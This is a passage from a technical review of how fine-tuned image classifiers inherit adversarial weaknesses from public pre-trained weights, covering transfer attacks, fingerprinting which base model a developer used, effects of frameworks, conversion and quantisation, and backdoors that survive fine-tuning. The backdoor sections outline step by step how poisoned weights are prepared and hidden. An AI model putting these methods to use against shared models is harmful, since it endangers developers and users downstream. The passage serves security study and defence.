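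Some colorisation classifiers may never have learned the task, which could explain why they appear to be by far the most vulnerable. Their error rates are almost exactly the 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100 that guessing would give. These rates include mistakes made before the attack, and the paper gives no clean accuracy for each family. Three colorisation models, including two very different networks, also have the same figure of 24.91% on Flowers, which is another sign of a fault.

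The other 16 pre-trained models show no consistent effect of architecture. On CIFAR-10, their error rates ranged from 47.71% to 63.37%, with the two transformers, both trained with DINO, near opposite ends of that range. ResNet-50 alone ranged from 47.71% to 61.03%, depending on how it had been pre-trained, and the old AlexNet did about as well as much newer designs. On Pets, all 16 models were within 6 percentage points of each other. Without clean accuracies, it is unclear how much of these differences the attacks caused.

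### Results by tuning method

The target's tuning method mattered more. Arakelyan and colleagues found that stand-in attacks succeeded almost as often as white-box attacks when the target's pre-trained layers were frozen, but were much less effective when the developer had updated every layer. This agrees with the drift argument and the earlier results on foundation models.

An attacker lost the most by not knowing whether the target's pre-trained layers were frozen, and the second most by not knowing the target's dataset. Not knowing the number of new classification layers hardly mattered. The researchers also tested whether average entropy, a measure of how evenly a classifier spreads its confidence over the classes, differed between groups of targets. They used an F-statistic, which stays near 1 when the groups do not differ. Comparing fully fine-tuned targets with frozen ones gave an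 F of 0.00 on clean images and 1,238.7 on attacked ones, so the tuning method made a visible difference to average entropy only on attacked images.

The paper's second attack, called the "backbone attack", shifts an image's features using only the public pre-trained model, without a stand-in. Arakelyan and colleagues report that it beat a black-box attack and nearly all the attacks that used stand-ins, and that it worked whichever tuning method the developer had used.

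The comparison with black-box attacks is weak. The researchers allowed Square Attack only ten queries per image, although their own review of earlier work gives a usual range of 1,000 to 100,000. Outperforming Square Attack at ten queries does not show that an attacker gains more from the public weights than from making many queries.

*Backbone is All You Need* independently tests the claim that the backbone attack approaches white-box success, by repeating the attack on synthetic-image detectors built on frozen transformers. The attack succeeded on 50% of the images that the CLIP detector had classified correctly, 51% for Swin and 28% for DINOv2, while white-box PGD succeeded on 100%, 100% and 62%. Telling real photographs from synthetic ones may depend on only a few features, which an attack that moves all the features as far as possible can miss.

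### Are the weights worth as much as everything else?

Arakelyan and colleagues' most striking claim is that access to the pre-trained weights is worth as much to an attacker as knowing everything else about the target's training. Their test used one pre-trained model, a ResNet-50 trained with SwAV:

1. They fine-tuned two sets of classifiers from the SwAV weights. The two sets matched in dataset, tuning method and number of new layers, and differed only in batch size (the number of images per training step), so their final weights differed.
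2. One set served as targets and the other as stand-ins. The stand-ins represented an attacker who knew everything except the weights.
3. They compared attacks from the stand-ins with the backbone attack, which represented an attacker who had only the pre-trained weights.

On average, the backbone attack did as well as the stand-ins or better.

The problem is in the second step, where the stand-ins began from the same SwAV weights as the targets, so the attacker who supposedly lacked the weights had the pre-trained ones and was missing only the target's final weights. When the pre-trained layers were frozen, the stand-in and the target were identical up to the new classification layers. The experiment therefore compared an attacker who had the public weights with one who also had the training recipe.

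The evidence supports the narrower claim that once an attacker has the right pre-trained model, knowing the details of fine-tuning adds little. For a developer, this means that keeping the dataset and training settings secret offers little protection if the pre-trained model is known. However, the evidence comes from a single pre-trained model, and the two attackers used different kinds of attack.

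Testing the original claim would require the attacker with the recipe to start from different weights. The researchers could have trained stand-ins from the SimCLR version of ResNet-50, using the target's dataset and settings, and compared them with stand-ins trained from the SwAV version. The medical-imaging experiments came closer to this design because they compared stand-ins that started from the target's public weights with stand-ins that started from random weights.

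The same limitation applies to all 20,000 comparisons, since every stand-in shared its target's pre-trained model.

### From one architecture to another

Researchers studied how adversarial attacks transfer between public models well before foundation models. In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Petrov and Hospedales (2019) tested whether attacks transferred between five ImageNet networks from the VGG and Inception families, partly because they expected web services to adapt such models for their own use.

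Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) benchmark newer networks and attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 from 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and tested them on other ImageNet classifiers. None of these models was fine-tuned for a new task, so the results show ordinary transferability between architectures. The table gives the share of images each model got wrong.

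| Attack made on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Iterative FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| With momentum and variance tuning | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 70.9% |

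Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the damage to ResNet-50 and reduced the damage to every other model. The extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to features of the source network that other networks do not share. A strong white-box attack can therefore be a poor test of transfer.

The momentum attack counters this by carrying over part of its previous direction at each step:

g_new = μ · g_old + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

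Here ∇L is the current gradient of the loss, the division scales it to a standard size, and μ sets how much of the old direction g_old remains. The attack then moves the image a small step in the direction of the sign of g_new. Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled gradient for one pixel is +0.3, +0.3 and then −0.1. Plain iterative FGSM would reverse direction at the third step, but the momentum attack has accumulated 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it continues in the same direction. Variance tuning adds a correction based on the gradients at nearby images, which further reduces the influence of local irregularities.

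GRA, another attack designed for transfer, raised the error rate on Swin to 70.9%, compared with 15.7% for plain iterative FGSM. Earlier studies that found low transfer rates between foundation models may therefore have underestimated them if they used a plain attack. However, 16/255 is twice the usual budget for such tests, and the ViT model was still right more than half the time.

### Transfer between foundation models

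*Backbone is All You Need* found that attacks on detectors built on frozen transformers succeeded about 56% of the time between Swin and CLIP, compared with the 8% to 10% seen earlier against DINOv2. The DINOv2 detector was also the hardest to fool when attacks used its own weights, so a mismatch between models does not fully explain its low rate. These results may not hold for Meta's later DINOv3, which needs its own tests.

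Even models trained by the same general method do not reliably share weaknesses. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) compared four CLIP-type models trained by different organisations. The attack used a patch for infrared images rather than a faint perturbation, so its success rates are not comparable with those above. Patches made on OpenAI's CLIP worked at least 94% of the time on that model, but averaged between 31% and 51% across the target models. Patches made on Meta's version averaged only 13% to 28%. OpenAI's and Meta's models had the same architecture, which suggests that a shared architecture helps an attack transfer much less than shared weights do.

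ALIGN, like CLIP, was trained on images and captions, but it has a very different architecture. According to *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026), ALIGN keeps some of its accuracy on adversarial examples made with CLIP. This robustness to examples made with another model would not protect ALIGN from an attacker who had ALIGN's own weights.

### When models share weights but not a task

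A common starting point does not guarantee that attacks transfer between models, either. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP and DenseCLIP, an object detector fine-tuned from CLIP. Both tested models used a ResNet-50 to process images, and the attack budget was 8/255.

| Attack | Detection score (clean: 24.0) | Retrieval score (clean: 46.24) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on CLIP | 20.3 | 0.1 |
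| PGD on DenseCLIP | 0.0 | 42.08 |
| Two-stage attack on both models | 5.1 | 0.24 |

The detection score is mean average precision, which measures how well the model finds the right objects in the right places. The retrieval score is the percentage of searches in which CLIP ranked a correct match first. PGD destroyed the performance of the model it targeted but did little harm to the other. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attack on the detector was overly specific to detection features, such as the boxes drawn around objects. Fine-tuning had also changed the image network, so drift may have contributed.

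Liu and colleagues then split the perturbation budget, using 6/255 against the detector and the remaining 2/255 against CLIP. The combined perturbation badly damaged the performance of both. A single altered image can therefore defeat a pre-trained model and a model derived from it at the same time. But the first stage used the detector's weights, which an attacker who had downloaded only CLIP would not have.

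## Repeating the test on other frameworks and training services

A developer's choice of training platform can affect inherited vulnerability even when the architecture and target data stay the same. The platform may be a software framework, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, or a hosted service that trains models for its customers. Platforms can differ in at least five ways:

| What differs | Example | Why it could matter |
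|---|---|---|
| Default training settings | Frozen layers, learning rate, number of epochs (passes through the training data) | They determine how far fine-tuning moves the model from the public weights |
| Catalogue of pre-trained models | Two sets of weights with the same name | An attack works best when computed on the exact weights |
| Preprocessing | Scaling pixels to between −1 and 1, or only subtracting an average | The same ε may allow different changes to the image |
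| Numerical implementation | An exact formula or a fast approximation | The same weights give slightly different outputs |
| Deployment | Conversion to another file format, or lower numerical precision | The deployed model may behave differently from the one the developer tested |

Some of these differences are easy to miss. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of a competition between training algorithms, reports that JAX, Google's numerical library, approximates a common activation function that PyTorch computes exactly. The two libraries also draw the random starting weights of a linear layer from different distributions. In transfer learning, the second difference should affect only the new classification layer, because the other weights come from the downloaded model.

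### Following the platforms' tutorials

Wang and colleagues followed the transfer-learning tutorials for Google Cloud ML, Microsoft's Cognitive Toolkit (CNTK) and PyTorch, and attacked the resulting classifiers by feature matching.

| Platform | Pre-trained model | Task | Training method | Budget (DSSIM) | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud ML | InceptionV3 | 5 kinds of flower | Linear probing | 0.001 | 96.5% |
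| Microsoft CNTK | VGG16 | 102 kinds of flower | Linear probing | 0.003 | 99.4% |
| PyTorch | ResNet18 | Ants or bees | Linear probing | 0.001 | 88.0% |
| PyTorch | ResNet18 | Ants or bees | Full fine-tuning | 0.001 | 87.4% |

These figures show that ordinary tutorial code could produce a vulnerable classifier on all three platforms. They can't be used to rank the platforms, because the task, pre-trained model and budget also differed between them.

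For the Google figure, Wang and colleagues attacked a model they had trained on their own computer, not the hosted service. They trained it with TensorFlow, following the tutorial's procedure. The tutorial used linear probing by default, and customers had to rewrite the sample code to use another method or pre-trained model.

The attack had its highest success rate on CNTK, but the researchers had changed the default settings. CNTK's tutorial recommended full fine-tuning of a ResNet18, but they used linear probing of a VGG16 instead. A developer who kept the defaults might have ended up with a much more resistant model.

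The CNTK test helps to explain why targeted attacks on the fully fine-tuned flower model succeeded only 1.1% of the time. Both tests used the same dataset and budget, so the difference in attack success probably comes from the training method, although the two models also started from different networks. The fully fine-tuned model was also more accurate on clean images, at 95.59% compared with 82.25% for the CNTK model.

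### Why full fine-tuning did not protect the PyTorch model

Full fine-tuning made almost no difference to the ants-and-bees classifier. Wang and colleagues suggest that training was too short and the learning rate too low to change the weights much. They trained this model for 25 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, and the flower model for 150 epochs at 0.01.

In plain gradient descent, each step moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of epochs therefore gives a rough idea of how far training could move them:

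- Flowers: 150 × 0.01 = 1.5
- Ants and bees: 25 × 0.001 = 0.025

By this measure, the flower model could change 60 times as much. The actual ratio also depends on the number of steps in each epoch and the size of the gradients. The gradients may have been small for ants and bees, because ImageNet already has a class for each and the pre-trained features would separate them with little adjustment. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much the features changed, so this explanation is untested.

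The difference in the number of classes exaggerates the contrast between the two models. With only two classes, every error is also a targeted success, since there is only one wrong answer. The fairer comparison is with the flower model's untargeted rate of 37.25%, which is still far below the ants-and-bees model's 87.4%. The researchers give no result for random noise on the ants-and-bees model, so some of its errors may be unrelated to the public weights.

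### Identifying the pre-trained model

An attacker may be able to find out which pre-trained model a developer used by querying the classifier. Wang and colleagues designed a method for doing this with linear probes, which compute class scores as W · T(x) + B, where T(x) is the features, W is their weights, and B is one constant per class.

The attacker takes a candidate pre-trained model and searches for a "fingerprint" image that makes all of the model's features zero. If the developer used that model, W · T(x) is zero and the classifier's output depends only on the constants B. These constants are nearly equal, so the classifier gives every class about the same probability. If the developer used a different model, the same image produces non-zero features and the probabilities are usually very uneven.

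The researchers measured unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth. For n class probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / 2n

If a classifier gives each of four classes a probability of 0.25, G is 0. If it gives one class 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, G is 0.72.

They tested seven linear probes, each built on a different pre-trained model, with ten fingerprint images for each candidate. The average coefficient was at most 0.058 when the candidate was right and at least 0.443 when it was wrong, so a threshold of 0.1 identified all seven models. The method even distinguished two versions of Google's InceptionV3 with the same architecture but different weights.

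The test also worked on the three platforms. The coefficient G for the correct model was 0.061 in the Google test, 0.0045 for CNTK and 0.004 for PyTorch. The PyTorch figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because G cannot exceed 0.5 with two classes. Any picture to which the classifier assigns probabilities between 40% and 60% would also score below 0.1.

A small catalogue makes identification practical because the attacker must prepare fingerprints for every candidate pre-trained model. PyTorch's catalogue had six image classifiers at the time, so testing ten images for each would take only 60 queries. An unlisted or private model would match none of the fingerprints.

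The method also needs the probabilities for all classes, so it wouldn't work on a service that returns only the winning label. An attacker could instead make one adversarial image from each candidate and see which of them worked. The method also fails when the developer has changed the copied layers. On the traffic-sign and flower models, every fingerprint gave a coefficient above 0.839, even those made from the correct pre-trained model.

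### TensorFlow and PyTorch on a desktop and a phone

A framework could also affect robustness through its own calculations. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati (2021), in *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms*, compared TensorFlow and PyTorch using three networks pre-trained on ImageNet. They selected 3,000 photographs that every model classified correctly on a desktop computer and attacked them in three ways:

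- FGSM, with a budget of 0.005 (about 1.3 steps out of 255 if pixels run from 0 to 1);
- BIM, which repeats FGSM in ten smaller steps, with the same budget;
- Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original photograph for as long as the model still gets it wrong.

They then saved the altered images and ran them through mobile versions of the models on an Android phone. The table shows which framework's model was more robust, and the answers were the same on the desktop and the phone.

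| Architecture | FGSM and BIM | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
| ResNet50 | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
| InceptionV3 | PyTorch | TensorFlow |

Neither framework consistently produced more robust models. The differences may not come from the frameworks, because each supplied its own ImageNet weights and preprocessed images differently. TensorFlow's ResNet50 took colour channels in reverse order and subtracted each channel's mean, while PyTorch's subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. TensorFlow's advantage reversed on InceptionV3, which would be unexpected if its calculations made models more robust. Loading the same weights into both frameworks would separate the effect of the software from that of the weights.

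Moving a model to the phone rarely changed the result. The clearest exception was Boundary Attack on PyTorch's MobileNetV2, where the success rate fell by 12.5%. This drop probably has more to do with the attack than with the phone. Boundary Attack produces images that are just across the boundary between two classes, so a tiny change can push them back. The attack should succeed every time by design, but its success rate was very low after the images were saved as ordinary files, which rounded their pixel values to whole numbers.

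The experiment shows that an attacker can prepare images on a desktop and use them against a phone, but it does not test inheritance because none of these models was fine-tuned. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati also describe a study in which Huang and colleagues extracted TensorFlow Lite models from apps in Google's store and looked for similar pre-trained models online. Attacks made with those public models fooled the apps' classifiers more often than attacks made without knowledge of the model.

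### Training the same network in four frameworks

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment*, avoided the problem of mismatched downloads by training the networks themselves. They used the same architectures and training settings in TensorFlow, PyTorch, CNTK and Apache MXNet. The image classifiers were two small networks for handwritten digits and two larger ones for CIFAR-10.

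Boundary Attack succeeded on every image in every framework. Results varied for FGSM and for an attack that changes single pixels. Guo and colleagues concluded that CNTK generally produced the most robust models, while PyTorch and MXNet models tended to be more vulnerable.

Their scoring method makes the size of this advantage hard to judge. For each attack, they rescaled the success rates so that the most robust framework scored 0 and the least robust scored 1:

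P = (success rate − lowest rate) / (highest rate − lowest rate)

They then added the scores for the three attacks. If an attack succeeds on 60%, 60.5%, 61% and 62% of images in the four frameworks, the scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Success rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 100% would give the same scores. CNTK's totals of 0.00 to 0.02 on three of the four networks therefore show that it had the lowest or very nearly the lowest success rate under each attack, but not how far the other frameworks were above it.

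Chance in training is another possible explanation. Guo and colleagues trained each network five times in each framework but kept only the version with the best validation accuracy. They repeated each attack ten times, but this averages out only the randomness in the attack, not in the training. The networks also differed in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, CNTK's version of VGG-16 had the lowest of the four, 82.77%, while the supposedly more fragile PyTorch and MXNet versions had 86.12% and 86.52%.

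The experiment used no public pre-trained weights, so even a reliable ranking of the frameworks would reflect general robustness rather than inherited vulnerability. A framework that produces more robust models from scratch could still offer vulnerable pre-trained models for fine-tuning.

### Converting a model to another format

Developers often train a model in one framework and run it in another. Conversion should leave predictions unchanged, since the weights are the same, but it sometimes reduces accuracy substantially. When Guo and colleagues converted a ResNet-20 from TensorFlow to CNTK, its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 82.66% to 74.35%. Most of their other conversions did not affect accuracy.

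Guo and colleagues traced individual images through the two versions. In an early layer, the outputs agreed to about six decimal places, but by the last layer, one version gave the highest score to class 0 and the other to class 8. The researchers concluded that small computing differences between frameworks can grow as they pass through a deep network.

A software fault seems at least as likely. The same network lost 5.6 percentage points when moved to a web browser, and its outputs again diverged layer by layer. In that case, the developers of TensorFlow.js, the browser version of TensorFlow, confirmed a bug in how it handled one type of convolution.

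In *Assessing Robustness of Image Recognition Models to Changes in the Computational Environment*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues provide further evidence that ordinary rounding is fairly harmless. They ran ImageNet classifiers at three levels of compiler optimisation, and no predicted labels changed, even at the most aggressive level, which allowed the software to break the usual rules for rounding. However, converting a ResNet101 from PyTorch to TensorFlow Lite changed 37% of the labels. The original model was right on about 82% of images, so at least 19% of all images must have gone from a correct label to a wrong one.

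Louloudakis and colleagues used only clean images, but Openja, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022) also tested adversarial ones in *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models*. They trained networks in PyTorch and in Keras, which runs on top of TensorFlow. They converted each network to ONNX, an open exchange format, and to Apple's Core ML format, then tested the converted models on adversarial images made using the original networks.

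Conversion to ONNX left the attacks' success rates almost unchanged. Conversion from Keras to Core ML gave a very different result:

| Keras model | FGSM, original | FGSM, Core ML | Boundary, original | Boundary, Core ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 46.1% | 90.5% | 100% | 90.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 43.8% | 89.4% | 100% | 89.5% |

Openja and colleagues conclude that Core ML models are more vulnerable, but the adversarial images may instead have reached the converted models with the wrong pixel scale or layout, which would have made them unreadable. The rate for both attacks on both converted models was almost exactly 90%, the error rate expected from guessing on datasets with ten classes. The converted models classified ordinary test images as accurately as the originals, so conversion probably didn't damage the weights. Sending unaltered images through the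 same attack code would show whether that code caused the errors.

A conversion fault can also make a model look resistant, because its features may no longer match those the attacker computed. A tester should therefore compare the outputs of the original and converted models on clean images before attacking either.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's numbers at lower precision, so that it takes less memory and usually runs faster. A typical phone version replaces 32-bit decimals with 8-bit integers and recovers an approximate value when needed:

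value = (stored integer − zero point) × scale

With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 10, the model stores a weight of 0.733 as 47 and reads it back as (47 − 10) × 0.02 = 0.74. Thousands of such rounding errors shift the class scores slightly.

Eslami Abyane and Hemmati found that quantisation lowered the success rate of every attack on every model they tested. The median reduction was 3.55% for FGSM, 2.43% for BIM and 23.77% for Boundary Attack. The largest reduction was 37.5%, for Boundary Attack on PyTorch's InceptionV3. They recommend quantisation as a lightweight defence.

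The experiment does not support that recommendation. The researchers made every adversarial image on the unquantised desktop model and then replayed it on the quantised one, so they measured how well attacks transferred between two slightly different models. Boundary Attack's images lost the most effectiveness because they lie close to the boundary between classes. If a wrong class leads by 0.01 and quantisation shifts the scores by 0.02, the prediction can return to the right class, but a lead of 0.5 would survive. An attacker who expects quantisation could aim for a larger lead or compute the attack on a quantised copy.

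Guo and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, judging quantised models unreliable. Quantisation hardly affected accuracy on the original test images but lowered it on images they had altered with automated testing tools. On Android phones, ResNet-20's accuracy on the altered images fell from 77.70% to 73.49%, and LeNet-5's from 89.24% to 83.31%.

The two studies disagree largely because of how they chose their images. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati used images designed to fool the unquantised model, which gave the quantised one an advantage. Guo and colleagues generated images to expose differences between the unquantised and quantised models, which would tend to reveal the quantised model's mistakes. Neither choice shows how a quantised model responds to an attack made for it.

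Quantisation probably offers little protection against feature matching. Its effect is similar to a small drift in the features, and feature matching still worked on the ants-and-bees model after full fine-tuning. But none of these studies tested the attack on a quantised fine-tuned model.

### Current platforms

Wang and colleagues tested platform tutorials from 2018, and the defaults may have changed since. They did not test Amazon's services or models from Hugging Face, a large public model library. Their success rates should therefore not be read as estimates for any service a developer would use now.

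PyTorch and TensorFlow are still in development. *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (2026) checks seven libraries for numerical disagreements, including PyTorch 2.12.0, TensorFlow 2.21.0 and Keras 3.14.1. CNTK is not one of the seven, but this alone does not show whether Microsoft still maintains it.

Recent comparisons of frameworks have concentrated on speed and clean accuracy, and their results conflict on both. In *Performance comparison of medical image classification systems* (2025), the same architecture reached 98.22% accuracy in PyTorch, 97.9% in JAX and 97.63% in Keras on 64 × 64 images, but JAX did best on smaller ones. *Comparative Analysis of CNN Performance in Keras, PyTorch and JAX on PathMNIST* (2025) reported 76% accuracy for JAX and 86% for PyTorch on images of tissue. Because these differences are inconsistent, they may reflect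 implementation details more than the frameworks themselves.

In transfer learning, the starting weights can also differ between frameworks. *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification* (2025) reports that InceptionV3 pre-trained on RadImageNet, a collection of medical scans, performed better in TensorFlow than in PyTorch. The published weights were different for each framework, and the PyTorch weights made training unstable. The researchers also had to trace TensorFlow's source code to find default settings not exposed in its interface. Two developers who report using "InceptionV3 pre-trained on RadImageNet" may therefore have started from different weights, and an attack developed on one set may not work on the other.

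These 2025 studies did not attack their models. It is unclear whether anyone has run a controlled comparison of inherited vulnerability on current platforms. Such a test could proceed as follows:

1. Load the same pre-trained weights into both platforms and check that they produce the same features for clean images.
2. Fine-tune both models on the same data, with the same preprocessing, frozen layers, learning rate and number of epochs.
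3. Attack both with the same adversarial images, computed from the public weights. Any difference beyond the variation between repeated training runs would point to the software.
4. Restore each platform's default settings one by one, and repeat the attack after each change.
5. Convert or quantise the models as the developer would for release, then attack the deployed versions directly.

A hosted service may not let customers choose the pre-trained weights or inspect the layers. The tester can still train a classifier with the service's default settings and query it with adversarial images made using each likely pre-trained model. If images made with one model fool the classifier much more often than the rest, that would suggest that the service uses that model and that its default training does not remove the weakness.

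## Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker has trained into a model's weights. The model behaves normally unless an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, in which case it gives a label the attacker chose. Ordinary adversarial weaknesses arise without tampering, and an attacker searches for a perturbation that exploits them, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor changes the model so that a chosen pattern will work.

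*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a research programme on backdoors that US intelligence began in 2020. It describes "natural trojans", mistaken shortcuts that a model learns from its training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit such a shortcut just like a planted trigger, and the two can look alike from outside. A test for a planted backdoor therefore needs the control described earlier, a model fine-tuned from a clean copy of the weights.

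### Why fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

A conventional backdoor ties the trigger to one of the model's output classes, so replacing the classification layer breaks the link. An attacker can avoid this by tying the trigger to an internal representation instead. Let T_K(x) be the output of layer K in the tampered model, δ the trigger and x_t a clean image of the target class. The attacker trains the model so that, for almost any image x,

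T_K(x + δ) ≈ T_K(x_t)

As in feature matching, a model whose layers are frozen up to layer K will usually give both images the same label, but here the attacker adjusts the weights as well as the image.

Full fine-tuning may weaken the link, but only as a side effect, because the developer's clean images never pair the trigger with the correct label. The drift bound suggests why a planted link could outlast an ordinary feature match. In the earlier example, an attack with a feature mismatch of 0.2 was certain to work only while the combined drift stayed below 0.3. A backdoor that cuts the mismatch to 0.02 raises that limit to 0.48.

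### Latent backdoors in partly frozen models

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, planted backdoors for classes that the public model did not yet have. They called these latent backdoors and made them as follows:

1. Retrain the public model to recognise the target class, using a few images of it and many images of other classes.
2. Compute a trigger, a square covering 4% of the image, that moves the features at a chosen layer towards those of the target class.
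3. Adjust the weights to make the match closer.
4. Restore the original classification layer, which removes the target class from the outputs, and publish the model with advice on which layers to freeze.

The backdoor becomes active when a developer fine-tunes the model for a task that includes the target class, for instance by adding a certain employee to a face-recognition system. The table gives the share of triggered images that the fine-tuned model assigned to the target class.

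| Task | Frozen layers | Success, 3 to 50 target images | Success, one target image | Clean accuracy, tampered weights | Clean accuracy, original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 of 4 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 6 of 8 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 14 of 16 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

Accuracy on clean images was little help in detecting the backdoors. It fell substantially only in the face model, and a developer without the original weights would have nothing to compare that accuracy with.

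The attack also worked when the attacker's pictures came from a different source than the developer's. It succeeded on every triggered image when the attacker used smartphone photographs of American stop signs, and 90.8% of the time with five pictures of a person's irises cropped from online headshots.

Whether the backdoor survived depended on which layers the developer froze. In the face model, Yao and colleagues planted the backdoor at layer 14. It survived when the developer froze the first 14 or 15 layers, but its success rate fell to 0% when fine-tuning changed any earlier layer. The same trigger square stopped working once training had overwritten the tampered weights, which is good evidence that those weights caused the effect.

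The researchers tried four defences on the face model:

- Neural Cleanse, which searches each class for an unusually small pattern that turns other images into that class, reconstructed a pattern unlike the real trigger.
- Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, reduced the attack's success only with a heavy loss of accuracy.
- Blurring the input brought success below 20%, but clean accuracy fell below 65%.
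- Fine-tuning more layers removed the backdoor completely.

The last defence can lower clean accuracy when data is scarce, as full fine-tuning did in the 2018 face-recognition experiments.

### Attacks designed for full fine-tuning

Newer attacks can survive even when the developer updates every layer. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) present one, TransTroj, in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*. Its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes each pixel value by at most 10 of 255 steps. They first use ten reference pictures from the internet to compute a pattern that makes images resemble the target class even in the clean model, then retrain the model to strengthen the resemblance. They reason that the developer's own pictures of the target class will help preserve the features that the trigger imitates.

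Three tampered networks (ResNet-18, VGG-11 and ViT-B/16) kept their backdoors through 20 epochs of full fine-tuning on each of six tasks, including classifying traffic signs and pets. The trigger worked on 91.47% to 100% of images in all 18 combinations of network and task. BadEncoder, an older attack, worked on less than 10% of images in 13 of them. The learning rates were only 0.0001 and 0.00001, so fine-tuning may not have changed the features much, though the same training left BadEncoder mostly ineffective.

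TransTroj's main comparison does not include the trigger's success rate on models fine-tuned from clean weights. This control matters because the trigger pattern already partly worked on the clean model, and its perturbation budget is larger than the common 8/255. Some of TransTroj's success may therefore come from ordinary inherited weakness rather than the backdoor.

Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, also conceal the backdoor before release. They fine-tune ten models to imitate what a developer might do, and compute a trigger within 8/255 that works on all ten. They train the public model on the expected task and the backdoor together, then train it to stop responding to the trigger. In a ResNet-50 for satellite and aerial scenes, the trigger worked on 0.01% of images before the developer's fine-tuning and on 87.05% afterwards. Testing the downloaded model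 would not have revealed the backdoor, even to someone who knew the trigger.

This trigger also comes from models without a backdoor, so the same doubt applies, but one of the defence tests helps to answer it. The researchers used a clean reference model to purify the tampered one, then fine-tuned the purified model normally. The trigger then worked on only 19.93% of images. If the pattern alone had caused the 87.05%, it should have worked about as well on the purified model, so most of the effect probably came from the planted weights.

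### Other datasets, architectures and platforms

The usual success rate counts images that the model would have assigned to the target class anyway. Jin and colleagues therefore also report a flip rate, the share of images from other classes that change to the target label when the trigger is added. The two rates differ greatly on tissue images with only two classes, tumour and no tumour, where Yao and colleagues' older method had a success rate of 57.02% but a flip rate of 1.89% on a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50.

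The next table gives flip rates after full fine-tuning on UC Merced, a collection of aerial photographs. The attacker prepared the backdoor on a different collection of similar scenes.

| Pre-trained model | Clean accuracy | Flip rate, Poison-then-Hide | Flip rate, latent backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.00% | 87.46% | 0.14% |
| CLIP | 92.27% | 48.91% | 0.62% |
| DINOv2 | 91.34% | 39.74% | 0.87% |

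The clean accuracies are for the Poison-then-Hide models. The CLIP flip rate is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way, because it comes from only five runs.

The attacker still has to anticipate the developer's task. Jin and colleagues prepared a backdoor on photographs of house numbers. The flip rate was 45.22% when they fine-tuned on house numbers too, but 0.04% when they fine-tuned on handwritten digits, although both datasets have the same ten classes.

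Backdoors have therefore survived full fine-tuning on several kinds of image and in both convolutional networks and transformers. There is much less evidence about training platforms. TransTroj started from weights supplied by PyTorch and Hugging Face, but none of the three studies compared frameworks or fine-tuned a tampered model through a hosted service. A platform's defaults would probably matter most for the 2019 attack, which needs frozen layers.

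### CLIP and small add-on modules

Results for CLIP vary with the attack and the fine-tuning data. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) reports an average attack success rate of 94.17% after three epochs of fine-tuning on 30,000 clean images. In *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (2024), the success rate was 10.09% after all of CLIP was fine-tuned on labelled ImageNet photographs. *Neural Antidote* (2025) suggests that fine-tuning often fails because developers have too few images for the number of weights. This could explain the difference, though the two experiments also used different attacks and training objectives.

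*Neural Antidote* proposes adjusting the text prompts that CLIP compares with each image. This reduced the average success rate of seven attacks to 0.39%, with 58.86% accuracy on clean images.

With LoRA, a parameter-efficient method, the developer trains only a correction ΔW to the downloaded weights W:

W′ = W + s · ΔW

where s is a scaling factor. The tampered weights remain in the sum, so the correction has to counteract the backdoor. In language models, LoRA removes backdoors less well than full fine-tuning does, according to *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026). For image classifiers, Jin and colleagues report a single run, in which a ResNet-18 kept a success rate of 54.98% after LoRA training. That figure includes images already in the target class, so the backdoor's own effect was smaller.

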